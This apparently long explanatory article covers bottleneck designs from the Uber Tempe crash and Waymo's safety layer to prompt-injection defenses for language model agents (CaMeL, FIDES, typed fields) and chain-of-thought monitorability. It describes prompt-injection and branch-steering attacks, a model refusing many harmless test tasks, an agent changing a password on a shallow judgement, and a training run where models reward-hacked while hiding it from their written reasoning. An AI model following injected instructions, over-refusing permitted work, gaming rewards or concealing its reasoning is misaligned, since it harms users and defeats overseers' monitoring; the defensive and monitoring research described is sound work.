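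| Seconds before impact | Category | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the left of the car |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches between vehicle and other | Switches between stationary and along the left lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's way |
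| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane, fully in its way |

Her successive positions showed that she was crossing the road, but the system discarded that history each time it changed her category. When the category stayed the same for a moment, the system predicted that she would travel along the left lane, as a vehicle or a bicycle would.

The system never classified her as a pedestrian. The NTSB attributes this to her crossing where there was no crosswalk, since the design did not consider jaywalking pedestrians. The system assigned no goal to pedestrians far from a crosswalk, so it could predict their crossing only from their observed speed, and only while it kept classifying them as pedestrians.

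The system recognized the emergency 1.2 seconds before the impact, but it was designed to suppress braking for one second to avoid reacting to false alarms. After that second, it could no longer prevent the collision, and it did not brake hard because it was not designed to do so just to soften an impact. The design relied on the human operator to intervene.

The NTSB found that the probable cause was the operator's failure to watch the road because she was distracted by her phone. It listed Uber's inadequate assessment of safety risks and poor oversight of operators among the contributing factors. Uber later changed the software so that an object keeps its history when its category changes.

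Testing the path predictor with one fixed category per object would not have revealed this flaw, which appears only when the category changes from frame to frame while the object keeps moving. An exhaustive check of the symbolic part is therefore useful for safety only if it includes the encoder's mistakes and the order in which they can occur.

### What self-driving developers build now

Developers of self-driving cars disagree about whether to keep such a list. An end-to-end system is a single neural network that turns raw sensor data directly into driving commands. Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026) names Tesla, Wayve and Waabi as developers of such systems.

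Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several US cities, combines the two approaches. According to Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025), its encoder produces both a structured description of objects, their attributes and the road layout, and embeddings, which are long lists of unnamed numbers. *ML at Waymo* (Tsui, 2026) shows both going to the part of the network that plans the car's path. Training adjusts the whole chain together, as in an end-to-end system.

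Information also reaches the decision through the embeddings, so the structured description is not a bottleneck, and nobody can verify the planner by listing its possible descriptions. Such leakage is a problem in concept bottleneck models but is deliberate in this design. Waymo instead has a separate layer in the car test each path that the network proposes, and says that the structured objects make this validation possible.

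Suppose one rule is that no path may come within a meter of a pedestrian. (This example is invented; Waymo doesn't publish its rules in that post.) It is easy to verify that the layer applies this rule to every pedestrian on the list. But if the encoder misses someone, the layer may approve a path straight through them. The objects and the embeddings come from the same encoder, so one failure could affect both the plan and its check.

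Using several kinds of sensors reduces this risk, because darkness affects a camera but not a lidar, which measures distances with its own laser light. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) calls a combination of sensors indispensable. But it isn't sufficient. The car in Tempe had lidar, radar and eleven cameras, and its sensors detected the woman before it hit her.

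Proponents of end-to-end systems argue that no list can name everything that matters on a road, and that a network trained on the whole task can learn which details to keep. One of Waymo's own examples supports this. If a vehicle is on fire ahead, the lanes beside it may be free, so a description of objects and lanes can make the road look passable. Waymo added a vision-language model with broad knowledge of the world to recognize such scenes and suggest another route.

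The main argument against end-to-end designs is that they are hard to check. Srikanth Thirumalai, Waymo's vice president of onboard software, told Axios that purely end-to-end designs fall short of the company's safety standard for a service as large as its own. Waymo says it has tried them, but it also has a commercial interest in arguing against them because, as Axios notes, stricter standards would favor the company with the longest record. An end-to-end car could also have a separate safety layer, but a layer that reasons about pedestrians needs a description of where they are, so the developer would still have to build an object encoder.

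Waymo's safety record is good. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) reports an independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety. Over about 50 million miles, Waymo had 1.28 crashes per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers. According to the company's own figures, which cover more than 170 million miles up to the end of 2025, Waymo had between 82% and 92% fewer crashes in three categories: those involving airbag deployment, any injury, and serious injury or death. By June 2026 the total had passed 270 million miles, according to Waymo (2026).

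These figures compare Waymo with human drivers, not with end-to-end systems. They also reflect everything the company does, including its sensors, detailed maps and choice of routes, so they can't show how much the structured description contributes. They are strong evidence that a car can be safer than human drivers even when nobody has verified its encoder.

A low crash rate can hide a specific fault. NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, had documented Waymo cars in Atlanta and Austin driving past stopped school buses with flashing red lights and extended stop arms. Waymo recalled its software and said that the correction was fully in place by November 17, 2025. On November 6, 2026, NHTSA opened an inquiry covering 2,895 vehicles into whether the correction had worked. The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query* reports that most of the known incidents happened after the correction.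 Waymo's recall filing mentioned no collisions, so these incidents would not show up in crash statistics.

"A school bus has stopped with its stop arm out" is easy to name and has a clear rule. With a structured description, engineers can check whether the car recorded the stop arm, and so tell an encoder mistake from a policy mistake. If the description includes the stop arm and the policy drives on anyway, an exhaustive check can find the fault. If the stop arm is missing from the description, only better perception and more testing will help.

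## Language model agents that receive typed fields instead of raw text

A language model agent is a language model that can use tools, such as programs that search the web, send mail or make payments. Much of its input is text written by strangers. The agent can misread this text, just as a car's perception system can misread a road. The text may also contain instructions meant for the agent, which the agent may follow. Security researchers call this prompt injection.

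Prompt injection happens because the model receives the user's request and a stranger's text as one sequence of words. Willison (2025) writes in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* that nobody knows a reliable way to make a model obey the request and only process the other text. The software company Archestra lists Microsoft 365 Copilot and Notion AI among the products that have been vulnerable. In *Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation*, Jacob, Alghamdi and colleagues (2025) tested an agent that used GPT-4o to arrange meetings by email. The agent revealed private calendar entries in 63% of its exchanges with a hostile correspondent.

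Coarsening can keep a stranger's instruction from reaching the part of the agent that chooses actions, if that part receives only typed fields such as "yes, March 14, high priority" instead of the raw text.

### Separating the planner from the reader

Willison (2023), in *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*, proposed splitting the agent into two language models and an ordinary program. The planner takes the user's request and decides which tools to use, but never sees untrusted text. The reader processes untrusted text but has no tools. The program, called the controller, runs the tools and passes values between the models. A request to summarize the latest mail works like this:

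1. The planner asks for the latest mail. The controller fetches it, stores it as variable 1, and tells the planner only the variable's name.
2. The planner asks for a summary of variable 1. The controller gives the mail to the reader and stores the summary as variable 2.
3. The planner asks the controller to show variable 2 to the user.

The planner never receives the text of the mail, so it can't choose an action based on what the mail says. Willison's only exception lets the model that reads the mail report a result that ordinary code can validate, such as one category from a fixed list. He still called his solution "pretty bad" because it makes assistants harder to build and less pleasant to use.

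Jacob and colleagues turned the exception into a general design. Their reader may return whole numbers, decimal numbers, yes/no answers and choices from a fixed list, alone or in combination, but no free text. In this design, the reader is an encoder and the planner is the policy. Messages for which the reader returns the same fields belong to the same cell.

### Listing every plan

Suppose a user wants an agent to enter meeting requests from mail into a calendar. For each mail, the reader reports whether it asks for a meeting, one of 366 dates and one of three priorities. The planner then has

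2 × 366 × 3 = 2,196

possible inputs. A designer can run the planner on all of them in advance, which takes about six hours at ten seconds each, and store the plans. Ordinary code can then check that no plan sends mail, deletes anything or changes a day other than the one in the date field.

Storing the plans matters because language models usually pick their words partly at random, so a second run might produce a different plan. The list is valid only for this request, and only if the planner receives no other input. If the planner also received the calendar, the designer would need a new list for every state of the calendar, so it's better to let ordinary code check for conflicting appointments.

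If a mail doesn't ask for a meeting, the date and priority fields are irrelevant, so a reader that works correctly needs only 1,099 of the 2,196 combinations. The check still has to cover them all, because a hostile mail might make the reader return any of them. A camera's errors come from glare or darkness, but an attacker can choose the mail reader's errors, so an error rate measured on ordinary mail is a poor guide to the risk. A check of every combination remains valid even if the attacker fully controls what the reader returns.

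With even one free-text field, a designer can no longer list every possible input. A subject line of 100 lowercase letters and spaces has 27¹⁰⁰, or about 10¹⁴³, possible values, and some of them are instructions. A 64-bit whole number can take about 1.8 × 10¹⁹ values, and a list of five dates about 6.6 trillion. Jacob and colleagues allow numbers because a single number can't express a command, and they keep lists short because a long one could encode text. These rules keep instructions out, but a designer who wants to list every plan also has to restrict each number to a small range.

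### CaMeL: tracking where each value came from

Some values, such as an email address, can't be chosen from a short list. The controller can pass them along in variables that the planner can't read, but the values may still be wrong. For example, a user asks the agent to send Bob a document and says that Bob's address is in the meeting notes. The planner writes a correct plan, but if someone has tampered with the notes, the reader may extract a different address. The agent then sends the document to a stranger, even though it followed the plan exactly.

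Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind pointed out this flaw in 2025, in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design*, and built a system called CaMeL to fix it. Suppose the user wants to send Bob a reminder and his address is in the last mail. CaMeL then works as follows:

1. Using only the user's request, the planner writes a short program in a restricted version of the programming language Python. The program fetches the mail, has the reader extract the address, and sends the reminder there.
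2. An interpreter, which is ordinary code, runs the program. It attaches tags to every value that record, as *CaMeLoT* (2026) explains, where the value came from and who may read it. A value computed from other values depends on their sources too.
3. Before each use of a tool, a policy (here a security rule written in code) examines the tool, the values and their tags, and allows or denies the action. The address came from a mail, so the interpreter sends the reminder only if the address is already known and trusted. Otherwise it can ask the user.

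Someone has to write and maintain these rules. Willison also worries that people who are asked to approve too many actions will start approving everything.

CaMeL's planner doesn't see any of the fields the reader returns, not even a yes/no one. The program it writes can branch on those fields, but the planner has to write every branch in advance. A program with three yes/no branches in a row has at most eight paths, so a person or another program can inspect them all before anything runs. *CaMeLoT* adds temporal logic, a formal language for describing properties of whole runs, to verify CaMeL's plans without running them.

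### FIDES: labels that include the type

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes FIDES, a Microsoft system that lets the planner decide one step at a time. FIDES labels each value as trusted or untrusted and records who may read it. If Ann, Ben and Carla may read one document, and Ben, Carla and Dev may read another, only Ben and Carla may read a text that combines the two.

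The labels also apply to the planner's record of the conversation. Once that record contains untrusted text, FIDES treats the planner's next decisions as untrusted and can block consequential actions such as payments. To avoid this, FIDES hides untrusted values in variables and shows the planner the rest.

When a decision depends on hidden text, the planner can query the reader for an answer of a fixed type. FIDES adds the type to the label and ranks types by how much information they can carry, from yes/no answers up to free text. A rule can then let the planner act on an untrusted yes/no answer but not on an untrusted sentence.

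Suppose the user wants a calendar entry if any of the last three emails contains a meeting request. The planner fetches the emails into a variable and asks the reader whether they contain one. If the answer is yes, the planner has the reader extract the details into a second variable, which the planner passes to the calendar without reading it. Only 1 bit of information from the emails reaches the planner. The three fields in the earlier example would carry up to log₂ 2,196 bits, or about 11.1.

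### What these designs guarantee

*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) defines CaMeL's main guarantee, control-flow integrity. The agent can take only the actions in a plan fixed by the user's request and other trusted information, such as tool descriptions. Untrusted text can influence which branch of the plan runs, but it can't add a new one. Security rules also limit which values may go into which tools and who may receive them. These protections hold even if the model that reads the untrusted text is manipulated.

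The guarantee doesn't cover whether the returned values are true. An email can announce a meeting that nobody has arranged, and the agent will enter it on a valid date. Costa and colleagues note that an email could also make the reader return an empty summary.

A designer can limit the effect of false values. Jacob and colleagues built a shopping agent whose reader scores each product review from 0 to 10 on how strongly it supports the product and on its relevance. The planner receives only the median scores and the number of reviews. If five reviews have support scores of 2, 3, 3, 4 and 5, replacing the 2 with a false 10 raises the median from 3 to 4 but the average from 3.4 to 5. Someone who can post many false reviews can still shift the median.

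The rules may also permit an unwise action. In one of Costa and colleagues' banking tests, the user asked the agent to change a password if it found a suspicious transaction. The agent judged a transaction suspicious because the amount was large, and changed the password without reading what the payment was for. The rules allowed this because the agent had used only trusted data.

FIDES controls direct flows of information but not everything an observer can infer. If an agent sends a message only when a confidential file contains a certain name, the message reveals that the name is there, whatever its text. Blocking such inferences would rule out most useful actions after an agent has handled confidential data.

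Mistakes in the code that enforces the guarantee can also break it. According to Peters-Gill and colleagues, Garby and colleagues found that CaMeL's interpreter can leave a value marked as trusted even though it depends on an untrusted condition.

Untrusted text can also reach a planner when one agent gives another a task. Suppose a coordinating agent puts text from a database into its instructions to a mail agent. The mail agent treats these instructions as a request from its user, so its planner reads the untrusted text. Peters-Gill and colleagues prove that protecting each agent separately can't rule this out if any tool returns untrusted data and the agents can freely pass results on. Their extension, multi-CaMeL, sends instructions and data in separate fields. The receiving planner can't read the data, and the interpreter rejects instructions that depend on a tool's output.

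### How many tasks agents still complete

AgentDojo, a common test of such defenses, has 97 tasks in simulated office, travel, banking and Slack environments. According to *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025), the original CaMeL stopped nearly all the attacks in AgentDojo while completing about as many tasks as before.

Costa and colleagues found a larger drop in task completion with FIDES in 2025. Averaged over the four environments, an unprotected agent using GPT-4o completed 84% of the tasks, and FIDES with its security rules completed 50%. An ordinary agent under the same rules completed 42%, so hiding untrusted text recovered some of the loss. The rules reduced successful attacks from 152 to zero. However, these tests left out the fixed answer types because most AgentDojo tasks don't need them.

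Jacob and colleagues did test typed fields, on three agents that have to act on what strangers write:

| Agent | Model | Tasks completed with raw text | Tasks completed with typed fields | Successful attacks with raw text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shopping | GPT-4o | 21.8% | 22.4% | 31.7% |
| Scheduling | GPT-4o | 90.0% | 91.0% | 63.0% |
| Fixing software bugs | GPT-5.2 | 68.3% | 45.0% | 98.9% |

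No attack succeeded when the agents received typed fields. The fields did not reduce performance where a few scores or dates contain what the planner needs, but they reduced the number of successful bug fixes by a third. The bug-fixing planner receives the type of bug, the expected size of the repair, and the suspicious files and line numbers. Two bugs that need different repairs can produce the same fields. For example, both may involve the same lines, but the correct behavior may be to return zero in one case and show an error message in the other. The agent can compensate only by working out the intended behavior from the code.

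In October 2026, Peters-Gill and colleagues tested newer models on a version of AgentDojo that splits each environment's tools among several agents, and on AssetOpsBench, which covers the management of industrial equipment. The table compares agents without CaMeL to agents with multi-CaMeL:

| Model | AgentDojo version, without | AgentDojo version, with | AssetOpsBench, without | AssetOpsBench, with |
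|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 91.1% | 84.4% | 88.4% | 67.9% |
| GPT-5.5 | 86.6% | 66.0% | 87.5% | 79.5% |
| GPT-4.1 | 78.4% | 24.7% | 81.2% | 48.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.3% | 26.8% | 75.9% | 50.9% |

The two strongest models lost much less than the older ones, probably because they are better at writing a complete program in advance. But each lost about 20 percentage points on one of the tests. Fable 5's first two figures are also too favorable, because they exclude the tasks it refused, leaving only 45 of the 97. On all 97 tasks, its rate fell from 69.1% to 52.6%.

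Most of the failures occurred because the planner had to commit to a program before seeing any data, and the data then required a step that the program didn't contain. In other cases, one agent couldn't find the requested data and returned data for a different period or machine, and the program continued without detecting the substitution.

### Tasks where the text determines the plan

Some tasks can't be planned in advance because no single sequence of actions solves them for all possible data. Costa and colleagues call these tasks data dependent. A request to follow the instructions in a letter is data dependent, but a request to pay a known amount to a known person is not. By their count, 20 of AgentDojo's 97 tasks are data dependent, and 16 of those are in banking and Slack. FIDES deliberately blocks many of the banking tasks because they require the agent to read a file and follow its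 instructions.

Li, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *AgentDyn*, use a narrower definition and find only six AgentDojo tasks that require replanning. They built a test of 60 tasks, all of which require it, set in online shopping, software projects and daily life. The tasks also contain helpful instructions from third parties, such as a shop's request to log in before paying. Without a defense, GPT-4o completed 53% of the tasks, Gemini 2.5 Pro 52% and Claude Sonnet 3.5 60%, but with CaMeL none of the three models completed any.

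That result applies to a planner that fixes its whole program in advance. A planner with typed fields could handle the shop if its reader could return "login required". The designer would have to anticipate this and every other obstacle a website might present, and add each one to the list. Li and colleagues didn't test such a design, but they did test DRIFT, which makes an initial plan and can approve departures from it. With the same three models, DRIFT completed 30% to 37% of the tasks, and 0.8% to 3.1% of the attacks succeeded.

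### Agents that operate a screen

This problem is harder for agents that control a computer by looking at the screen and clicking, because nearly every step depends on what has just appeared. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) adapted CaMeL to such agents. Before seeing the screen, the planner writes a program that covers the situations it expects. A second model then describes what is on the screen, and a yes/no check, such as whether this is the login page, determines which branch of the program runs next.

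These programs average 213 lines and 40 branches, compared with 52 lines and 4 branches for AgentDojo. Forty yes/no branches give 41 paths if they form a single tree, but about 1.1 trillion if they run one after another, so inspecting every path may no longer be practical.

The researchers tested agents on OSWorld, a set of tasks in ordinary desktop programs. Of 109 tasks that Claude Sonnet 4.5 had solved without restrictions, the restricted agent solved 28% on its first attempt and 57% within five, although someone would have to recognize which attempt had worked. Without restrictions, UI-TARS, a small open model, solved 60 of the 339 tasks that a program can grade. With restrictions, it solved 51 on its first attempt and 77 within three, but a separate model wrote its plans in the restricted runs.

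Typed fields also offer less protection when an agent operates a screen. A click is two whole numbers, and a screen of 1,920 by 1,080 pixels has about 2.1 million possible clicks. But the same click may close a window on one page and delete a file on another, so a list of possible clicks doesn't show what the agent can do, and it is hard to write a security rule for a click.

A misleading page can also make the second model return a false answer and send the program down the wrong branch. Foerster and colleagues call this branch steering. They tried checking the answers against the page's underlying code and another model's judgment, but some misleading pages passed these checks. The attacker can only trigger actions already in the plan, but a web-browsing plan contains many clicks.

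### Training models to ignore such instructions

The alternative is to train a model to ignore instructions in untrusted text and let it read everything. The model can then respond to a login page or a detailed bug report even if nobody has defined a field for that information. Li and colleagues found that Meta SecAlign, a model trained this way, had the best balance on their test. It completed 55% of the tasks, and 9% of the attacks succeeded.

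Newer models resist more attacks without CaMeL. When Peters-Gill and colleagues ran 949 attacks against each model without it, 36.1% succeeded against GPT-4.1, 1.5% against Fable 5 and none against GPT-5.5. Multi-CaMeL therefore prevented no attacks on GPT-5.5 in this test, and it reduced the share of tasks completed by 21 percentage points.

Still, this is weak evidence that GPT-5.5 is safe from attackers who adapt. Li and colleagues suspect that developers have trained newer models on the widely used attacks that such tests contain. Peters-Gill and colleagues cite a large public competition in 2026 in which attackers who could adapt succeeded against every leading model tested. Even for the attacks in their own test, 949 failures are consistent with a success rate of up to 0.4%. At that rate, an attacker who made 1,000 independent attempts would have a 98% chance of at least one success.

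Training can also reduce usefulness. Fable 5 refused 52 of the 97 harmless tasks. That count apparently includes any task it refused in at least one of the three versions of the test, since it solved 67 without CaMeL. Peters-Gill and colleagues suggest that the model may associate the test environment with attacks, in which case it might refuse less often in ordinary use.

The better choice depends on what a successful attack could do. An agent that only summarizes web pages for its user can reasonably rely on training. For an agent that can move money or send confidential files, a guarantee that doesn't depend on the attacker's skill may be worth a loss of 10 or 20 percentage points. A designer can also combine the approaches by using a trained model as the reader and restricting only the consequential actions.

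The components for building these agents are already available. Jacob and colleagues note that most model providers can force a model's output into specified fields, and the code for CaMeL and FIDES is public. Archestra, a vendor, presents the dual-model pattern as its answer to prompt injection, but its description is not evidence of how well the pattern works for customers.

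## Concept layers and written reasoning inside large language models

Typed fields limit what an agent's language model receives, but the model is still a large neural network that nobody can read. Researchers have tried to put the coarse step inside the model, as a layer of named concepts or a set of discrete codes. Many current models also write out their reasoning in ordinary words before they answer. This text can serve as a bottleneck without extra design, but only if the answer has to pass through it.

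A language model splits text into tokens, or words and pieces of words. At each position, its layers compute a hidden state, a long list of numbers. A final matrix turns the hidden state into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and the model uses these scores to pick the next token.

### Building named concepts into the model

The simplest design keeps the concepts outside the network. *Concept Bottleneck Large Language Models* (2024) describes earlier systems called Text Bottleneck Models, in which GPT-4 labels each text with concepts and a linear predictor classifies the text from those labels alone. This requires querying a large model for every text. The paper's own models contain a layer in which individual neurons learn named concepts. They don't need GPT-4 to label the concepts, and they can handle classification datasets of more than 500,000 texts. They can also generate text.

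A classifier for restaurant reviews may need only a few dozen concepts, but a model that generates text on any subject needs far more than anyone can list. Designers of generative models have therefore added an unlabeled channel to carry information that the named concepts leave out.

The company Guide Labs used this design in Steerling-8B, a model with 8 billion parameters, which it released in February 2026. Guide Labs' *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* explains how the company built it:

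1. A program extracted hundreds of millions of free-form tags from millions of documents and merged them into a fixed list of concepts. The list has 33,732 entries, according to Classmethod's *Can You See What's Inside?* They range from broad topics such as politics to narrow ones such as ranked-choice ballot counting, and include styles such as sarcasm.
2. A trained annotator labeled the passages of a training text of more than a trillion tokens with these concepts.
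3. The model learned to predict missing tokens and the concept labels at the same time. Its concept layer sits between the last ordinary layer and the final matrix.

The score of a token y is then a sum,

score(y) = Σ over concepts c of φ_c(y) + ρ(y),

where φ_c(y) is the contribution of concept c. Some of the concepts are named and some are unnamed ones that the model found during training. The remainder ρ(y) belongs to no concept, and Guide Labs describes it as a small correction term.

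Suppose two tokens compete to come next (the numbers are invented):

| Part of the score | "fever" | "goal" |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 3.0 | −0.5 |
| Sport | −0.2 | 2.5 |
| Unnamed concepts | 1.0 | 1.6 |
| Remainder | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Total | 3.9 | 3.7 |

If someone switches off "medicine", the score for "fever" drops to 0.9 and the score for "goal" rises to 4.2, so the model ranks "goal" above "fever". One can calculate this without running the model again because the parts add up exactly. With an ordinary model, one can only estimate such effects or test them one at a time.

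People can still interpret some of the unnamed concepts. In *Discovering Human-understandable Concepts in Steerling-8B* (2026), Guide Labs identified some of them afterward, including one for British spelling, one for "you" in six languages and one for broken Unicode characters.

### What the concept layer costs

The layer accounts for 4% of the model's parameters, or about 320 million. On average, Steerling-8B scores about 10% below open models of similar size on standard benchmarks. Those models were trained with 2 to 16 times as much computation, so this comparison can't show how much of the difference is due to the concepts.

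Guide Labs also ran a better test, training smaller models with and without the layer over a thousandfold range of computation. It concludes that the layer's penalty does not grow with scale. However, it found a small, fixed shift in the exponents of the scaling laws, the formulas that describe how the best model changes as computation increases. The effect of a fixed shift in an exponent can still grow with computation. For example, a shift of 0.01 changes the result by a factor of 1.07 for every thousandfold increase in computation. That would be a modest penalty, but the experiments stop at 8 billion parameters.

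### What the named concepts don't explain

Guide Labs does not claim that people can understand the whole model. The concept layer comes last, so it shows which concepts raised a token's score, but not how the earlier layers arrived at those concepts. When the model works on a later token, its attention mechanism reads hidden states from earlier positions without going through the concept layer.

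Most of the names also refer to topics. "This drug is safe for children" and "This drug is not safe for children" are both about medicine, drugs and children. The difference determines whether the advice is harmful, and the model probably has to encode it in the exact values of the concepts or in the unnamed channel. A reader who sees "medicine" as the main contributor learns little about which sentence the model is about to write.

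Like the image models described earlier, Steerling-8B can leak information through its concept values. Guide Labs gives the example of a "sports" concept that also carries information about gender. The effect of switching the concept off is still predicted correctly, but the name describes only part of the information the concept carries. A small remainder doesn't rule out this problem either, since unnamed concepts may account for most of the model's output.

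A forum post about the release, also titled *Steerling-8B*, objects that training a model to produce the right concept labels could make it look interpretable even if the concepts have no causal effect on its decisions. The architecture rules this out for the final scores, because every contribution is part of the sum that produces them. But the earlier layers may already have determined the answer and then encoded it in the values of suitable-looking concepts, which would not be visible in the sum.

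The list is far too long for a checker to test every combination of concepts. Even if every named concept were either on or off, there would be 2³³⁷³², or about 10¹⁰¹⁵⁴, combinations. Because the final step is a sum, a checker can still prove simple facts about a single token, as with the bird species. Proving something about a whole answer would require a model of how each token affects the next, which the concepts don't provide.

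### Discrete codes between the layers

*Codebook Features* (2023) describes a way to restrict the inner layers too. An ordinary layer can output any list of numbers. With a codebook, the network replaces that output with a combination of a few vectors from a fixed collection. The codebooks come after the attention heads, which fetch information from other positions, or after the feedforward blocks, which process each position separately.

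If a codebook holds 1,000 vectors and the network adds up 8 of them, there are about 2.4 × 10¹⁹ possible outputs, or about 64 bits. A model with 100 such heads could pass on 6,400 bits at every token. That is much less than the unrounded numbers could carry, but it still allows far too many combinations to list. People can, however, study one code at a time, for instance by collecting the texts in which it is active.

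The codebooks leave the residual stream intact. Every block reads from and adds to this running total, which is important for training deep networks. If only the feedforward blocks have codebooks, the attention heads can still add unrestricted values to the total. Attention is the only route between positions, so giving every attention head a codebook forces all information that moves between positions to pass through the codes. Steerling-8B has no such restriction.

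Researchers have since paid more attention to sparse autoencoders, the tool that supplied the features for Li and Shen's controllers. Researchers train them on a finished model, which goes on computing with its original hidden states, so the features are a description and not a bottleneck. Guide Labs cites evidence that autoencoders trained from different random starting points find different features, and a 2026 study by Korznikov and colleagues in which random autoencoders did as well as trained ones on two common kinds of test. (Guide Labs offers an alternative, so it has a reason to stress these results.)

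### When written reasoning is a bottleneck

Current models often write thousands of words of reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. Call the user's request X, the written reasoning Z and the answer O. The text is a strict bottleneck if

P(O | X, Z) = P(O | Z),

which means that once we know the text, the request tells us nothing more about the answer.

Ordinary models don't satisfy this. When the model writes its answer, it can attend to the request as well as the reasoning. It can also read the hidden states behind each written word, which contain much more information than the word itself. A model may therefore work out the answer from the request and write a plausible explanation that had no effect on that answer. Guide Labs says more generally that training does not couple the generated text to the computation that produces the answer.

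A model with a concept layer has to compute its output from the concepts, but it is unclear what their values mean. In written reasoning, the words have more or less their usual meanings, but nothing in the model's architecture forces the answer to depend on them.

A designer could force it by giving the text to a second model that receives neither the request nor the first model's hidden states. This resembles the split between reader and planner in the previous section. The second model would perform worse whenever the text left out something it needed, and there are too many possible texts for anyone to list what it would do with each one.

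Even in an ordinary model, the text is partly a bottleneck for problems that need more sequential steps than the model has layers. A layer can use only the results of lower layers, at its own position and at earlier ones, so the top layer's results can get back to the bottom layer only as a written token. Suppose a network has 100 layers and a problem needs 1,000 steps in strict sequence, one per layer. The model must pass through its layers ten times, writing at least nine tokens along the way. A problem with 100 steps or fewer would not need any intermediate tokens.

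Written reasoning can also be useful to a reader without being a bottleneck. *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory* (2026) measures this usefulness with two ideal monitors, which are programs that try to detect some property of the model's answer. One is given only the request, and the other is also given the reasoning. If the first is right 80% of the time and the second 95%, the reasoning adds 15 percentage points. In *Monitoring Monitorability*, monitors given the reasoning did better than monitors given only the model's actions, and longer reasoning was usually easier to monitor.

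### Necessary text with missing reasons

In *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary*, Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model's written reasoning is reliable when the model can't find the answer without it. They used hard problems with many possible answers, including medical diagnosis, and counted the reasoning as necessary if the model had less than a 1% chance of giving the answer without it.

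They then removed one fact about the patient and observed how often the model still gave that answer. Suppose it gives the correct diagnosis 50% of the time with the fact and 40% without it. The fact must then have influenced at least

(0.50 − 0.40) / 0.50 = 20%

of the correct answers. If the written reasoning mentions its influence in only 2% of them, the text leaves out at least nine-tenths of the cases in which it mattered.

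In the diagnosis task, the patient's sex influenced at least 19% of the correct answers and a clinical attribute influenced at least 24%, yet the reasoning almost never mentioned either influence. Bürger and colleagues explain that a model may need to write to convert laboratory values into familiar units, but can then take the patient's age into account in a single pass through its layers. The age can therefore affect the answer without passing through the text, even though the model needs the text to reach that answer.

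The experiments covered four models from the Qwen-3 and Gemma-4 families and used harmless tasks. Considering a patient's sex in a diagnosis is acceptable, so the results don't show that models conceal bad intentions. The method works only on averages, so it can't identify which individual answers a fact influenced. Bürger and colleagues expect the written reasoning to become reliable when the property of interest itself takes many consecutive steps to work out. Monitoring was nearly perfect in earlier experiments by Emmons and colleagues, which probably met that condition.

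### Harder problems without written steps

How much a model can do without writing is therefore important to measure, and it has grown quickly. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests models before their release, reports in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several of the properties that make models monitorable are weakening. The technical report behind it, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), adds that some are weakening faster than the institute had anticipated.

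One of AISI's tests uses mathematics problems that models have to solve without writing any steps. According to the Chinese news site 凤凰网, in *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The earlier models that AISI tested had reached about 6 minutes. (These times are estimates of difficulty. The model itself doesn't take 40 minutes.)

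*What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that models can reason better without writing if they have lower perplexity after pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, or certain changes to their architecture. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, and lower is better. A model that typically gives the correct next token a probability of 1 in 8 has a perplexity of 8. Later stages of training can also make models better at controlling what their reasoning contains. OpenAI calls both abilities imperfect proxies for monitorability, but concludes that more intelligent models will be harder to monitor through their reasoning.

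One such architectural change may be the looped transformer, which sends its data through the same layers several times before it writes a token. *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) cites a press report that Astra has this design. In the 1,000-step example, going through the 100 layers twice before each token would reduce the minimum number of intermediate tokens from nine to four.

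### A penalty that reached the reasoning

Training can also change what the text reveals while the model still writes it. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes a small training run, separate from any released model, in which a penalty for reward hacking also affected the written reasoning. Reward hacking means getting a high score by a shortcut instead of doing the task. Cheng (2026) quotes the results in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*:

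- Features of the solutions that are typical of reward hacking became 26% more common.
- Words related to hacking became 61% less common in the reasoning.
- The share of hacks that the reasoning did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

If the 26% increase means 26% more hacks, every 100 hacks at the start became 126 by the end, and the number not mentioned in the reasoning rose from about 11 to 46. Someone who only searched the reasoning for suspicious words would have concluded that hacking was declining.

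In a comparable run where the penalty was computed without the reasoning, the model kept mentioning its hacks about as often as before. This is good evidence that the penalty caused the change, though it comes from one pair of runs.

The result fits the view in *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) that written reasoning is a learned representation like any other inside the network. Training shapes it to produce good outputs, and its contents depend on the pressures applied. Concept scores behave the same way when training rewards only the final label.

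### Will the reasoning stay readable?

The argument for protecting written reasoning is that it gives people a view of a model's intentions they would otherwise lack. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, concede that monitoring this reasoning misses some misbehavior, as every known method of oversight does. They recommend using it alongside other methods and ask developers to consider how design decisions affect it. AISI reports that no other method can fully replace it yet. Monitoring also takes little extra effort, because the models already write the text.

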